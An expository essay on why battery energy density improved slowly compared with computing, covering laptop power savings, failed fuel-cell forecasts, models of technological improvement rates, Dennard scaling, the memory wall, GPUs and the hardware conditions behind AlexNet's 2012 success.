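Chip makers have repeatedly found ways to print finer patterns on silicon, which let them fit more transistors into the same area. This works because a transistor is a switch, and a smaller switch can do the same job. The energy a battery can store, however, depends on how much material it contains, so cutting a grain of cobalt oxide in half leaves each piece with half the capacity. Smaller grains can raise the power, because ions travel a shorter distance, but the theoretical energy per kilogram stays the same.

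The physicist Fred Schlachter, quoted in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology*, wrote that electrons take up no space on a chip, whereas the ions in a battery "are large, and they take up space". The chemical reaction fixes the voltage, so a significant improvement requires a different chemistry. Capacity is also limited because a cell needs two units of cobalt oxide and six carbon atoms for every electron it delivers, and no manufacturing method can make those atoms lighter.

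Shrinking transistors also let chip makers build on what they already knew. Changing a battery material can make earlier knowledge useless, as when graphite failed in the solvent that worked with coke. Improving one part of a battery often means redesigning the others.

### What a new material has to do

The Academy lists seven conditions for a good cathode material. It should release a large and steady amount of energy as lithium enters, and take in a lot of lithium with little change in its structure. Ions should move through it quickly, and the process should be reversible. The material should also conduct electrons, resist dissolving in the electrolyte or absorbing it, and work near room temperature. A list this long eliminates most candidates. If one candidate in five met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in about 78,000 would meet all seven. This is only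 an illustration, because the conditions are not independent and chemists do not search at random. The list also leaves out cost, safety in an accident, and whether a factory can make the material by the tonne.

Researchers found several alternatives to cobalt oxide in the 1980s and 1990s, and all of them involved some sacrifice:

| Cathode material | Advantage over cobalt oxide | Main drawback |
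|---|---|---|
| Lithium manganese oxide (1983) | Cheaper metal, fast charging | Less energy; manganese dissolves in many electrolytes |
| Lithium nickel oxide | About 20% more energy per kilogram | Less stable |
| Lithium iron phosphate (1997) | Very stable, cheap ingredients | Lower voltage, poor natural conductivity |

Mixing materials can reduce these compromises. A little cobalt in nickel oxide, for instance, helps keep the nickel atoms in their proper layer. But chemists have to find each mixture by experiment and then test how long it lasts.

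Testing is slow because a battery has to survive years of use. At two full charges and discharges a day, 1,000 cycles take about 500 days. If the cell fails on day 400, the team has to change something and start again. Faster cycling saves time but can miss damage that comes with age, since unwanted reactions continue while a battery sits on a shelf. Edison had to withdraw his first nickel-iron cells in 1904 because a fault appeared only after they went on sale.

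Physics Today's *Can battery technology advance rapidly to “transform the prosperity of the world”?* (2014) quotes the journalist Christopher Mims, who wrote that turning a laboratory breakthrough into a product that works at scale takes years, and that the great majority of breakthroughs fail along the way. Lithium-air batteries, which would use oxygen from the air in place of a heavy cathode, are an example. At a 2009 symposium, the organisers said that no fundamental scientific obstacle prevented batteries from storing ten times as much energy per kilogram as the best ones then available. By the 2012 meeting, that optimism had almost disappeared, according to the American Physical Society.

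### How fast batteries have improved

By most estimates, the energy density of batteries grows by several per cent a year. In Scientific American's *The Challenge of Replacing Internal Combustion with Batteries That Don’t Combust*, the battery researcher Chuan-Fu Lin gave a figure of 5 to 8%. Physics Today reports that Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, put it at 5 to 10%, while Mims thought it was just a few per cent even in a good year. None of the three said which cells or years his estimate covered.

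Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, compiled 1,716 records of lithium-ion cells from 1990 to 2019. For each year, they took the 98th percentile of the energy densities that makers gave for commercial cells, which tracks the best products without relying on a single exceptional one. Between 1991 and 2018, this figure rose from about 80 to over 250 Wh/kg and from about 200 to over 700 Wh/L, an average growth of about 4.3% a year by weight and 4.7% by volume. Le Cras and Bloch (2016), in *From Volta to Li-ion batteries. Development of lithium secondary batteries*, updated in 2018, give a slightly higher end point of 280 Wh/kg, which implies 4.9% a year from 1992.

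Both results are just below the range Lin gave. At 5% a year, 80 Wh/kg would have grown to about 300 by 2018. At 8%, it would have grown to about 640, far above the ceiling for graphite and cobalt oxide. So only the lower end of the usual claim is a fair approximation.

Lithium-ion cells became smaller and lighter only slowly, but their price fell much faster. Ziegler and Trancik found that the price per unit of stored energy fell by about 13% a year between 1992 and 2016, after inflation, and by about 97% in total since 1991. They suggest that prices might have fallen even faster if makers had not also been trying to reduce the cells' size and weight.

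Lin blamed the slow gains in energy density partly on a lack of effort. He estimated that about 80% of investment went into incremental fixes, and he contrasted this with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Schlachter blamed the chemistry itself. Patent data support Schlachter, since Ziegler and Trancik found that yearly filings on lithium-ion technology had grown nearly 10,000-fold since 1977, with no comparable acceleration in energy density. This evidence is only suggestive, because the count started from almost nothing and many of the patents probably concerned cost or safety. Lin could also reply that most of the extra work was incremental.

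Energy density has also improved too unevenly for a single average to describe well. Lead-acid batteries went from about 16 Wh/kg in 1911 to about 30 a century later, or roughly 0.6% a year. Nickel-cadmium reached about 40 and nickel-metal hydride about 55. The first lithium-ion cells held 80, more than any of these. Changing the anode let Sony raise this to 155 by 2001 at the latest, a gain of at least 6.8% a year. Growth then slowed to an average of about 2.9% a year, reaching 250 Wh/kg in 2018, even though makers introduced new cathode materials.

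A forecast made in 1985 from the record of lead and nickel batteries would have been too low because it would have missed lithium-ion. By 2001, extending the growth of the 1990s would have produced a forecast that was too high, about 480 Wh/kg for 2018, which is nearly twice what the best commercial cells achieved.

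## Portable electronics with slowly improving batteries, 1991 to 2015

After 1991, the battery improved more slowly than any other major part of a laptop, yet laptops and phones became far more capable. *Energy Scavenging for Mobile and Wireless Electronics* (Paradiso and Starner, 2005) compared the progress of laptop parts from 1990 to 2003. The same researchers had given figures for this comparison in a 2004 book chapter, *Human Generated Power for Mobile Electronics* (Starner and Paradiso), using magazine advertisements for the best laptops on sale each December.

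| Part of the laptop | High-end model in 1990 | Improvement by 2003 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 40 megabytes | over 4,000 times | about 89% |
| Memory | 8 megabytes | 256 times | about 53% |
| Battery energy per kilogram | nickel-cadmium | 3 times | about 9% |

Processor clock speed rose nearly 200-fold, from 16 megahertz in 1990 to about 3 gigahertz. Wireless speeds rose about 27-fold, from 4,800 to 128,000 bits a second, then fell back to 19,200 in several American cities when the Metricom network closed.

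The threefold gain overstates the usual pace of battery progress because it includes the change from nickel-cadmium to lithium-ion. Lithium-ion cells alone improved by only about 4.3% a year. Starner and Paradiso advised designers to choose the battery first and build the electronics around it, because the battery was the part least likely to change during a 12-month development cycle.

### Run time depends on power as well as energy

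A device's run time follows from a simple division:

run time (hours) = stored energy (Wh) ÷ average power (W).

Designers who could not store much more energy could still lengthen run time by reducing power use, as Apple did with the 13-inch MacBook Air. The 2012 model had a 50 Wh battery, and Apple rated it at 7 hours of web browsing, which implies an average of 7.1 watts. The 2013 model had a 54 Wh battery and a rating of 12 hours, or 4.5 watts. The battery held 8% more energy, but run time rose by 71%, largely because a new Intel processor used much less power when nearly idle.

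To run for 12 hours at the old power level, the laptop would have needed a battery of about 86 Wh. Fitting that much energy into the same space would have taken almost 12 years of improvement at 4.7% a year, the average rate at which lithium-ion cells had gained energy per unit of volume. Both run times are the manufacturer's ratings for light use, and a laptop under heavy load would have run out much sooner.

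### Less energy per calculation

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Koomey, Berard and colleagues collected performance and power data for computers going back to ENIAC, announced in 1946. For each machine, they divided the number of calculations it could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. This ratio doubled every 1.57 years on average between 1946 and 2009, growth of about 56% a year. The trend became known as Koomey's law.

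Battery-powered devices benefited from work that chip makers were doing for other reasons. Smaller transistors were cheaper and faster, and they also used less power. Chip makers had to reduce the power each transistor used anyway, because densely packed chips would otherwise have overheated.

Jonathan Koomey said in *A new and improved Moore's law* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) that the amount of battery needed for a fixed computing load would halve every year and a half. Designers could instead keep the same battery and run time and double the performance. Koomey and colleagues expected laptop makers to prefer more performance, and sensor makers to prefer smaller devices that use less power.

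Chips also had far more room to improve than batteries. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could in theory become 10¹¹ times more efficient. By 2009 they had improved about 40,000-fold, leaving a further factor of roughly 2.5 million. The graphite and cobalt oxide cells of 2001 could have improved at most 2.4-fold without a change of materials.

Computing efficiency improved more slowly after 2000 than the long-run 2011 average. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey explained that his first study had not looked at those years separately. When he did, he found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years. At that rate, efficiency improves about 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 83-fold at the 2011 average. A forecaster using that average would therefore have been far too optimistic, even though the slowdown was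 already in the data.

Later measurements of supercomputers also show energy efficiency growing more slowly. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar found in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (2024) that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best systems improved from 4.5 billion calculations a second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes the trend as a doubling every 1.57 years.

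### Sleep states, screens and radios

Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, of the chip maker AMD, wrote in Electronic Design in 2016 that most computers run at full load only 1 to 2% of the time. Suppose a laptop, excluding its screen, draws 20 watts at full load for 2% of the time and 5 watts when idle for the rest. Its average power is 0.4 + 4.9 = 5.3 watts. Doubling its efficiency at full load would cut this average by only 4%, while halving its idle power would cut it by 46%.

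Engineers therefore divided chips into sections that could switch off separately. They usually provided several sleep states, since a deeper sleep saves more power but takes longer to wake from. They also let the processor run at a lower voltage when it had less work to do. The energy needed to switch a transistor is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 20% saves about 36% of that energy.

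Koomey and Naffziger found that the efficiency of AMD laptops in typical use doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. They divided an index of each laptop's maximum speed by an index of its average energy use, and assumed that people used the same share of the available speed each year. The result may therefore overstate the benefit to someone who used a laptop only to write letters, and it covers only AMD laptops.

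They also expected these savings to slow down, which follows from applying Amdahl's law to energy instead of time. If the idle power in the example fell from 5 watts to 0.1, the busy 2% of the time would account for 80% of the remaining energy. Any large saving after that would have to come from efficiency at full load, where progress was already slower.

Screens became more efficient too. According to Koomey and colleagues, liquid-crystal displays used about a third of the power of comparable glass-tube monitors, and LED backlights reduced this further. A laptop used a third to a fifth as much power as a comparable desktop. But a screen has to give off enough light to be visible, so its power cannot keep falling the way the energy per calculation can.

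Radio transmission also takes a lot of energy. Starner and Paradiso calculated that a phone transmitting at 0.6 watts and a million bits a second used 0.6 microjoules per bit, enough to read 60,000 bits from its flash memory. Storing data on the device could therefore save power. They suggested that mobile devices might soon store a good fraction of the web's unchanging pages, but phones came to rely on fast wireless connections instead.

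The power needed to transmit rises steeply with distance. Starner and Paradiso used a fourth-power rule, under which halving the distance to the receiver cuts the power 16-fold. Placing phone masts closer together could therefore save energy in the phone, although the network operator had to pay for the extra masts.

Phone makers also made room for bigger batteries. The first iPhone, in 2007, had a 3.5-inch screen and a battery of about 5.2 Wh. The iPhone 6 Plus of 2014 had a 5.5-inch screen and a battery of about 11.1 Wh, 2.1 times as much. Seven years of battery improvement at 4.7% a year would account for a factor of only 1.4. Most of the rest came from a physically larger battery, although the larger screen used some of the extra energy.

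In five years at the rates above, calculations per unit of energy would rise nearly fourfold and battery energy per kilogram by about 23%. Lower energy use was clearly the larger effect, but Cary Chin, a marketing director at the chip-design software company Synopsys, exaggerated when he told Mutschler, a reporter for Semiconductor Engineering, that it accounted for 99.9% of the improvement over five years and better batteries for 0.1%.

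### What batteries still prevented

In 2015 most smartphone owners still charged their phones every day. Makers had used much of the saved energy for faster processors, brighter screens and constant internet access. A simple phone could have run for weeks on one charge, but few buyers wanted to give up the other functions.

Phones also remained impractical for long periods of heavy computing. A phone drawing 4 watts would empty a 7 Wh battery in less than two hours. A battery with twice the energy would double that time, but it wouldn't let the phone draw 15 watts, because a thin case without a fan would become too hot to hold.

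Wearable computers had even less room for a battery. In the 1990s, Starner complained in *Human Powered Wearable Computing* that batteries made mobile computers bigger, heavier and less convenient. He later worked on Google Glass, a small display worn like spectacles, which Google sold to early users from 2013. It weighed about 40 grams and had a battery of about 2 Wh, enough for two hours at an average of 1 watt. Running it for eight hours would have taken 8 Wh, and at 200 Wh/kg a battery that size would have weighed as much as the whole device.

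Tiny wireless sensors use much less power, but someone has to replace their batteries. Roundy (2005) calculated that a typical sensor limited to a cubic centimetre needed a new battery at least every nine months. A building with 1,000 of them would need more than three battery changes a day.

Researchers tried to replace the battery with energy from the surroundings, but there was usually too little of it. Paradiso and Starner reported that a solar cell gave about 100 milliwatts per square centimetre in bright sun and only 100 microwatts in a typical office. Ordinary human movement could supply up to about 4 microwatts per cubic centimetre of generator, while a vibrating machine could supply up to 800, which could be enough for a simple sensor on a factory machine. Generators built into shoes produced more, 60 milliwatts in one design and 250 in another, but both were fragile.

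Hand cranking supplied enough power for radios. One minute of winding stored 500 joules in a spring, and the generator turned 40% of that into electricity. At that rate, charging a 30 Wh laptop battery would take nine hours of cranking.

### The forecast that laptops would run on methanol

Fuel cells seemed a more serious rival to batteries. In a methanol fuel cell, methanol and water react at one electrode and release electrons and hydrogen ions. The electrons flow through the device as current, while the ions cross a membrane to the other electrode, where they combine with oxygen and the returning electrons to form water. The user refills the cell with fuel instead of waiting for it to charge.

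In 2004 Starner and Paradiso wrote that several companies had announced prototype fuel cells for laptops, which should reach the market within a couple of years. Others were more cautious. Ed Fuhr, a manager at a power electronics maker, told Military & Aerospace Electronics, in *Portable power supports the digital battlefield*, that he expected nothing on the market before the end of the decade. Greg Ackerman, of the computer maker Kontron, thought phones would use fuel cells first and laptops later.

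Fuel cells did not become common in phones or laptops. In 2009 Toshiba offered the Dynario, a methanol fuel cell charger for phones and other small devices, but made only 3,000 for sale in Japan. Fuhr was right about the timing, but even he may have expected a larger market.

Starner and Paradiso had written that a laptop needed 30 to 50 Wh, which was too much for the smallest fuel cells and too little to justify the equipment in a standard one. Methanol holds about 5,500 Wh/kg, so a cell that turned a fifth of this into electricity would produce 1,100 Wh per kilogram of fuel. If the cell, pump and empty tank weighed 500 grams, a system with enough fuel for 40 Wh would weigh 536 grams and store only 75 Wh/kg, about half as much as a lithium-ion battery of 2001. With enough fuel for 400 Wh, it would store about 460 Wh/kg, nearly three times as much as the battery.

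Fuel cells made more sense for a soldier spending days away from a charger than for an office worker. The platinum in the membrane was expensive, and the flammable fuel created safety problems. Laptops also began to use less power and their batteries kept improving, so most owners had less reason to want a new power source. The forecast was based on existing batteries and did not account for these improvements.

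### Forecasting from rates of improvement

Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, asked whether energy technology generally improves more slowly than information technology. They grouped technologies by what they do, such as storing or transporting energy, and tracked the best performance in each group for more than a century where records allowed. Information technologies improved by 19 to 37% a year and energy technologies by 3 to 13%. Over 20 years, those rates would multiply the performance of information technologies by 32 to 540 and that of energy technologies by 1.8 to 11.5.

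Their explanation is that information systems are easier to divide into independent parts. Engineers can improve a computer's memory without redesigning its processor. Parts that carry a lot of power affect each other through heat and losses and must match closely to work efficiently, so engineers often have to change several at once.

Koh and Magee found no clear sign that progress was levelling off, while Paradiso and Starner wrote that battery capacity follows "flattening S-curves". Both descriptions fit the history of batteries, in which each chemistry's improvement slowed until a better chemistry replaced it. The long-term average rate of improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much an existing chemistry will improve over the next five years.

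A forecaster can use these ranges as a first guess for a new technology with a short record. Koh and Magee cautioned that their method was not suited to short-term forecasts or to particular devices. They also saw no consistent trend that would let lithium-ion batteries overtake lead-acid in energy stored per dollar, but the price of lithium-ion storage fell by about 13% a year between 1992 and 2016.

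*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how one part can slow the progress of a whole product. The product's cost is the sum of its components' costs. Changing one component can also change the cost of others, as when a new battery shape requires a new case. At each step, a computer picks a component at random, draws new random costs for it and all the components it affects, and keeps the new costs only if their total is lower than before.

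Improvement gets harder as the design gets better. Suppose a single component's new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If its current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. Larger groups are harder still, because several costs have to come out low together. After many attempts,

cost ∝ attempts^(−α), where α = 1 ÷ (γ × *D*).

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component, and *D* is the complexity of the design. Each component has its best chance of improving through the smallest group of components whose redesign can change its cost. *D* is the size of the largest of these smallest groups, which belongs to the component that improves most slowly. If γ is 1 and engineers make 1,000 times as many attempts, the cost falls about 1,000-fold when *D* is 1, but only tenfold when *D* is 3. The total number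 of components does not affect this long-run rate.

The model also predicts how steady progress will be. In a simulation where four components were equally slow to improve, the total cost fell fairly smoothly. When one improved much more slowly than the rest, it came to make up most of the cost, which stayed almost level for long periods between sudden drops. A forecaster who finds a single bottleneck should expect occasional sudden drops in cost and be wary of predicting their dates.

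Several of the model's assumptions limit its use. It counts attempts instead of years, so a forecast in years also needs an estimate of how quickly attempts accumulate. It chooses components at random, but Nathan Rosenberg found that engineers concentrate on the part holding them back. Costs in the model can fall towards zero, but a battery material has a physical limit. The value of *D* depends on how finely an analyst divides the product into components.

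Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested whether products with more connections between their parts improve more slowly. They had measured improvement rates for 27 technologies, ranging from 3 to 65% a year, but had no comparable data on the connections, so they instead counted words such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome" in the 100 most-cited patents for each technology. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56. About 69% of the variation in improvement rates remains unexplained, and word counts are a rough measure of how parts interact. The result supports the general idea but is too weak to forecast how fast a particular product will improve.

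Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated improvement rates for many more fields. They sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies and measured how central each technology's patents were in the network of citations between patents. Earlier work on 30 technologies with measured performance had shown that this centrality predicts the rate of improvement. The estimates ranged from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for some network-management software. Their online database gives forecasters an estimate even for a technology whose performance nobody has tracked.

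The highest estimates are the least certain, because they are more than three times the fastest rate in Basnet and Magee's data, and because most of the fastest technologies are software, for which there are few long records of performance. Singh and colleagues also describe progress as a random walk around a steady growth rate, so forecast errors tend to grow over longer periods. Even an accurate rate of improvement for batteries would not have predicted that the 2013 MacBook Air could run five hours longer than the previous model on almost the same battery.

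## Heat and memory limits in computers, and the wait for hardware in neural networks, 1970s to 2012

The savings in energy per calculation that let laptops run longer came largely from a method for shrinking transistors that IBM engineers published in 1974. In the early 2000s part of the method stopped working, and heat began to limit the speed of processors. Memory had already been falling behind processors in speed for years. Chip makers worked around both limits, and one of their workarounds, the graphics processor, also gave neural network researchers the hardware they had long been waiting for.

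### Why smaller transistors stayed cool

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing how it behaves. The designer divides every dimension and voltage by the same factor, κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. The current falls by a factor of κ, and the transistor switches κ times faster. Each circuit uses 1/κ² of the power and 1/κ² of the area, so the power per unit of area stays constant. The group tested this by making a transistor five times smaller. When they rescaled its voltage and current by five, its measured curves closely matched those of the original.

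The rule, now called Dennard scaling, follows from the formula for switching power:

power per area ∝ *n* × *C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *n* is the number of circuits per unit of area, *C* is the capacitance (the charge it takes to raise a circuit's voltage by one volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), κ was typically 1.4 per generation of chips.

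| Change in one generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per area | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2.0 |

If the voltage stayed fixed, a chip five generations after a 130-watt chip would use 4,000 watts at the same size. Even if designers never raised the clock speed, it would use about 700 watts.

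### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that, so designers who lower the supply have to lower the threshold too. But heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross a transistor that is switched off. This leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered, according to the National Research Council. At the traditional threshold of about 800 millivolts, the leakage was small enough to ignore. At 300 millivolts it would be 100,000 times larger.

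Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that leakage does not scale at room temperature. Engineers thus knew of the physical limit about 30 years before it stopped them, but they could not predict the date from the formula alone, because the date also depended on how much leakage buyers would accept.

Chip makers never followed the recipe exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, explain that designers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing equipment. They could do this because they had just switched to CMOS circuits, which use power mainly when they change state. The switch cut a processor's power consumption about tenfold. From the mid-1990s the voltage fell roughly in line with transistor size, but designers also doubled the clock speed in each generation instead of multiplying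 it by 1.4. Over the whole period, power per area rose 30-fold.

By the early 2000s, rising power use had cancelled out the savings from CMOS. The fastest chips were approaching 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling. Supply voltage hardly fell from the generation with 130-nanometre features onwards.

*Intel stops the clock race* (Silicon Semiconductor, October 2004) reported that Intel had dropped its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium, when its fastest processor ran at 3.6 gigahertz. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's later remarked that its readers would have been using 10-gigahertz machines if the trend before 2003 had continued. The end of falling voltages probably also explains much of the post-2000 slowdown in computing efficiency that Jonathan Koomey found.

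### Several slower cores

Making a single processor faster had become a very inefficient use of electricity. The National Research Council found that if Intel's i486 and its later Pentium 4 were built with the same type of transistor, the Pentium 4 would be about 6 times faster but draw 23 times the power. Intel's engineers had a rule of thumb that doubling the number of transistors in a processor made it only about 50% faster.

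Chip makers therefore began to put two or more complete processors, called cores, on one chip. If a designer lowers both the voltage and the clock speed of a core by 20%, its switching power falls to 0.8³, or 51%, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the old one but can do 1.6 times as much work.

But the work has to be divided between them. If a fraction *s* of a job cannot be split, Amdahl's law, adjusted for the lower speed of each core, gives the two slower cores a running time (1 + *s*) ÷ 1.6 times that of the single fast one. The job runs about 1.45 times faster when *s* is 10%, but more slowly than before when *s* is above 60%.

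Before multicore chips, an old program ran faster on each new computer without any changes. To use the extra cores, programmers had to rewrite it in parts that could run in parallel, and some programs could not be divided this way. Extra cores also did not restore Dennard scaling, since each one added heat. The National Research Council expected multicore chips to reach their own power limit within a few years.

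### The memory wall

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips known as DRAM. Makers of DRAM had concentrated on storing more data, and access times improved slowly. To reduce the waiting, designers put a small, fast memory called a cache on or near the processor to hold recently used data. If the processor finds what it needs in the cache with probability *p*, then

average access time = *p* × *t*(cache) + (1 − *p*) × *t*(DRAM).

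Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, estimated when making processors faster would no longer help. They assumed that processors improved by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%, so the gap widened by 68% a year. They also assumed, generously, that the cache would handle 99% of memory accesses in one processor cycle each, and that DRAM was only four times slower at the start. The average access would then take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

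Since at least one instruction in five uses memory, they placed the wall at an average memory access time of five cycles. Beyond that point, the processor finishes its other work before the data arrives, so a faster processor saves no time. By their figures, computers would reach the wall in late 2003.

Wulf and McKee added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts that computers would stop improving. It was wrong in at least two ways. *The Memory Wall Fallacy* identifies its fixed rate of cache misses as the main error. If an access to DRAM takes 200 cycles, cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the average memory access time from 3.0 cycles to 1.2. Designers could reduce misses by using larger caches and by fetching a block of neighbouring data on each miss.

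The other error was overestimating how fast processors would improve. The National Research Council puts the growth of single-processor performance at a little over 50% a year before the slowdown. At 50%, the predicted date of the wall moves from 2003 to 2008. If processors had improved no faster than memory from 2003 onwards, the average memory access time would have stayed at about 1.6 cycles and never reached the wall. By slowing processors, the heat limit eased the memory limit, at least for a single core.

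A cache usually needs six transistors to store one bit, while DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor, so a cache takes up a lot of expensive chip area. It also does little for a program that uses each piece of data only once. *Approaches to Addressing the Memory Wall (2002)* surveys other remedies, including faster ways of organising DRAM and putting it on the processor chip.

Adding cores made the problem even worse, because several cores share the same connection to memory. Their speed depends on bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second, as well as on the delay before it starts to arrive. Computers had slowed down less than Wulf and McKee feared, but Trader (2016), in *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends*, reported that processors were still pulling ahead of memory more than 20 years after their forecast.

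### Graphics processors and specialised chips

A graphics processor, or GPU, calculates the colours of many pixels at once. Its designers devote most of the chip to simple arithmetic units and less to the control circuits that make a single sequence of instructions run fast. When one group of calculations has to wait for data from memory, the chip switches to another group. This hides much of the delay if there is enough other work and enough memory bandwidth. Makers later placed stacked high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to supply that bandwidth.

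GPUs run poorly on jobs with few parallel steps or many branches, where each step depends on the last result. Programmers had to learn to write code differently for them. Graphics cards also had little memory, which soon mattered for neural networks.

A chip designed for one kind of calculation can save even more energy, because it does not power features that the calculation never uses. The obstacle is the money and time needed to design one. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites $30 million to $80 million and two to three years for a new chip.

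Few companies could justify the expense of developing a specialised chip while ordinary processors were improving quickly. Suppose a specialised chip is ten times faster than the ordinary processors on sale when its design begins. If those processors improve by 50% a year, they catch up in 5.7 years, and development takes up the first two or three of those years. If they improve by 20% a year, they take 12.6 years to catch up. The slowdown in general-purpose processors therefore made specialised chips a much better investment.

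### Measuring the lagging part of a personal computer

Faster hardware is useful only if software takes advantage of it. In *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) tried to measure what Thomas Hughes called a reverse salient, the part of a system that has fallen behind. They compared the speeds of 161 processors with the minimum speeds that PC games required, using 1,207 data points on games from 1996 to 2006, and did the same for graphics card memory.

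Games lagged behind the hardware throughout. The gap in processor speed grew to as much as 2,300 megahertz in 2003 and then narrowed, while the gap in graphics memory kept growing.

The measure shows which part was behind, but it does not establish that games were holding the computer back. A game's minimum requirement is the slowest machine its publisher will support, and the same game may look much better on a fast one. Dedehayir and Mäkinen suggest that publishers held requirements down until enough customers owned newer hardware. If so, the constraint was the old computers in people's homes.

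Measuring the gap as a difference instead of a ratio also affects the result. If graphics cards go from 8 to 256 megabytes and games always require a quarter of the maximum, the gap grows from 6 to 192 megabytes even though games have kept pace. The obvious explanation for the narrowing after 2003 is that clock speeds had stopped rising, and the improvement from extra cores does not appear in megahertz.

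### Neural networks before 2012

In 1976 Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford who worked on robot vision, wrote an essay called *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. He compared computers with animal nervous systems and concluded that the computers were far too weak. He thought the shortage of computing power was distorting research, because people spent their effort on problems that a faster computer would have removed.

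In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. He wrote that the computers available to a typical AI program had stayed at about one million a second from 1960 to 1990, because researchers had moved from large shared machines to cheaper ones of their own. Estimates of what a brain computes are very uncertain, and more power alone would not have been enough in 1976, because researchers did not yet know which programs could make use of it.

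Neural networks turned out to be such a method. A neural network has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training means adjusting the weights until the network gives the right answers.

Most of the main ideas existed by 1989. Hooker traces backpropagation, a way of working out how much each weight contributed to an error, to a first version in 1963 and reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small pattern at every position in an image, date from 1982. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train one to read handwritten digits. Training on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation.

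In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto produced the result that convinced most of the field. Their network, AlexNet, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used a different method. *Beyond Moore's Law (2025)* calls AlexNet the tipping point for deep learning on GPUs.

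In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, for five to six days on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the network across the two. They wrote that its size was limited by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and that faster GPUs and more data should improve the results.

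### How far hardware explains the delay

Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic. A 1989 workstation doing 1.4 million a second would have needed more than 10,000 years. The world's fastest computer in June 1993, a Connection Machine CM-5, ran at about 60 billion a second and could in principle have finished in about three months. So by 1993 the hardware limit was mostly price, because nobody would have lent a machine worth many millions of dollars to an unfashionable method for months.

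GPUs removed that limit. Hooker reports that Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Scarce labelled data is a serious rival explanation for the wait. Nobody had a collection like ImageNet before 2009, and a network with AlexNet's 60 million weights would have memorised a few thousand images. There would have been no suitable data for training such a network on the borrowed supercomputer of 1993. But data alone did not produce the breakthrough either. The ImageNet competition had offered a training set of similar size since 2010, and the winners of 2010 and 2011, using other methods, still had error rates of about 28% and 26%.

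A 2010 result isolates the effect of hardware better. Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Switzerland trained ordinary networks with plain backpropagation on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits that had been public since the 1990s. GPUs made it practical to use many large layers and a continual supply of slightly distorted copies of the images. The error rate fell to 0.35%, the best result on that set at the time. The team used no new algorithm or new labels, and the distorted copies show that computing power could partly make up for scarce data. However, recognizing digits is much easier than recognizing what is in photographs.

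The other rival explanation is that researchers lacked the techniques needed to train deep networks. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit's response as it passes back through the layers. The S-shaped response common in the 1980s has a slope of at most 0.25. After eight layers, the signal could shrink to 0.25⁸, or about 0.000015, of its original size unless large weights made up for it. The early layers would then hardly learn. AlexNet used units whose slope is exactly 1 whenever they are active. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that such units reached the same training error six times faster than S-shaped ones. If hardware speed doubles every two years, a sixfold gain equals about five years of hardware improvement.

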